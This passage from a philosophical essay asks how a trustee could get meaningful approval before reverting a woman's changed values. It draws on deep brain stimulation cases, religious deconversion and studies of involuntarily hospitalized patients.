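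Asking in both states would at least expose such a conflict. It could also show that the two states agree, that one of them cares much less about the result, or that a compromise is possible. According to *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, doctors can relieve mania in patients who have this treatment by reducing the stimulation or moving it to a different contact on the electrode. So in other cases a patient may not have to choose between leaving the stimulation fully on and turning it off. Similarly, the two Maras might both accept a plan that released a third of her savings now and kept the rest in trust for five years. Ruth would not learn this if she asked each only whether the trust should end.

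Nobody can hear from Mara with her old values restored without first restoring them, which is what she refuses. Even if the restoration were temporary, the restored Mara might refuse to give up her old values when it was due to end, and Ruth would face the same dispute with the positions reversed. Consulting a preserved copy avoids altering Mara, but it is still difficult to decide what to tell the copy.

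### Approval that would carry more weight

Approval counts for more when it comes from someone who remembers both sets of values and the reasons for each. For example, a woman might lose her religious faith, live without it for ten years and then return to it. Whether she is glad that nobody forced her back during those years or wishes somebody had, she knows what she would have lost by being forced. P, the former electrician, has similar knowledge of mania and recovery.

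However, remembering that one once held a value is not enough to make one impartial. The apostle Paul remembered what he had believed as Saul, but still judged his former self by his new convictions. A restored Mara might remember her year of indifference only as a kind of illness, because she would value family again. Ruth could check how well Mara understands the view she has given up by asking her to write the best case for it, then comparing the result with the letters Mara wrote when she held that view. A caricature would suggest that Mara's approval rests on a poor memory of the alternative.

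Evidence from other people would help if it included people who were not reverted. Suppose researchers followed 200 people whose values had changed after they signed instructions like Mara's. Trustees had restored the old values of 100 and left the other 100 alone. If nearly everyone in both groups were content, the researchers would learn very little. But if 30 of those left alone later wished somebody had stepped in, while only 3 of those reverted wished nobody had, that would be some evidence for reversion. A tendency to approve of one's current values could not explain these answers, because these people would be judging against the outcome they had lived with. The strength of the evidence would still depend on how the trustees had chosen whom to revert, and on whether reversion mainly suppressed regret rather than preventing it.

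Another approach is to ask about somebody else. For *Involuntary hospitalization for purpose of treatment*, Linstow and Urfer-Parnas (2025) interviewed nine detained patients with schizophrenia as they left hospital in Denmark. They asked the patients how they would react to meeting someone in the condition their own charts described. Ruth could ask Mara about a stranger whose adviser had flattered her into devotion to her family, and who now wanted to give them everything she owned. If Mara would let a trustee delay that woman's gift, she has accepted a reason for delay that does not depend on valuing family. Ruth could then ask how Mara's own case differs.

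Mara might also approve of how Ruth reaches a decision while opposing the decision. The American researchers asked patients how fair their admission had been, whether anyone had taken them seriously and how much chance they had to say what they wanted. Ruth can ask Mara the same questions before and after the ruling. If Mara loses and still says that Ruth heard her out, read the whole record and would have ruled for her on different evidence, her answer cannot be the result of restored values, because her values have not been restored. She may still think Ruth was wrong about the savings, and her approval of the procedure would not give Ruth permission to change Mara's mind.
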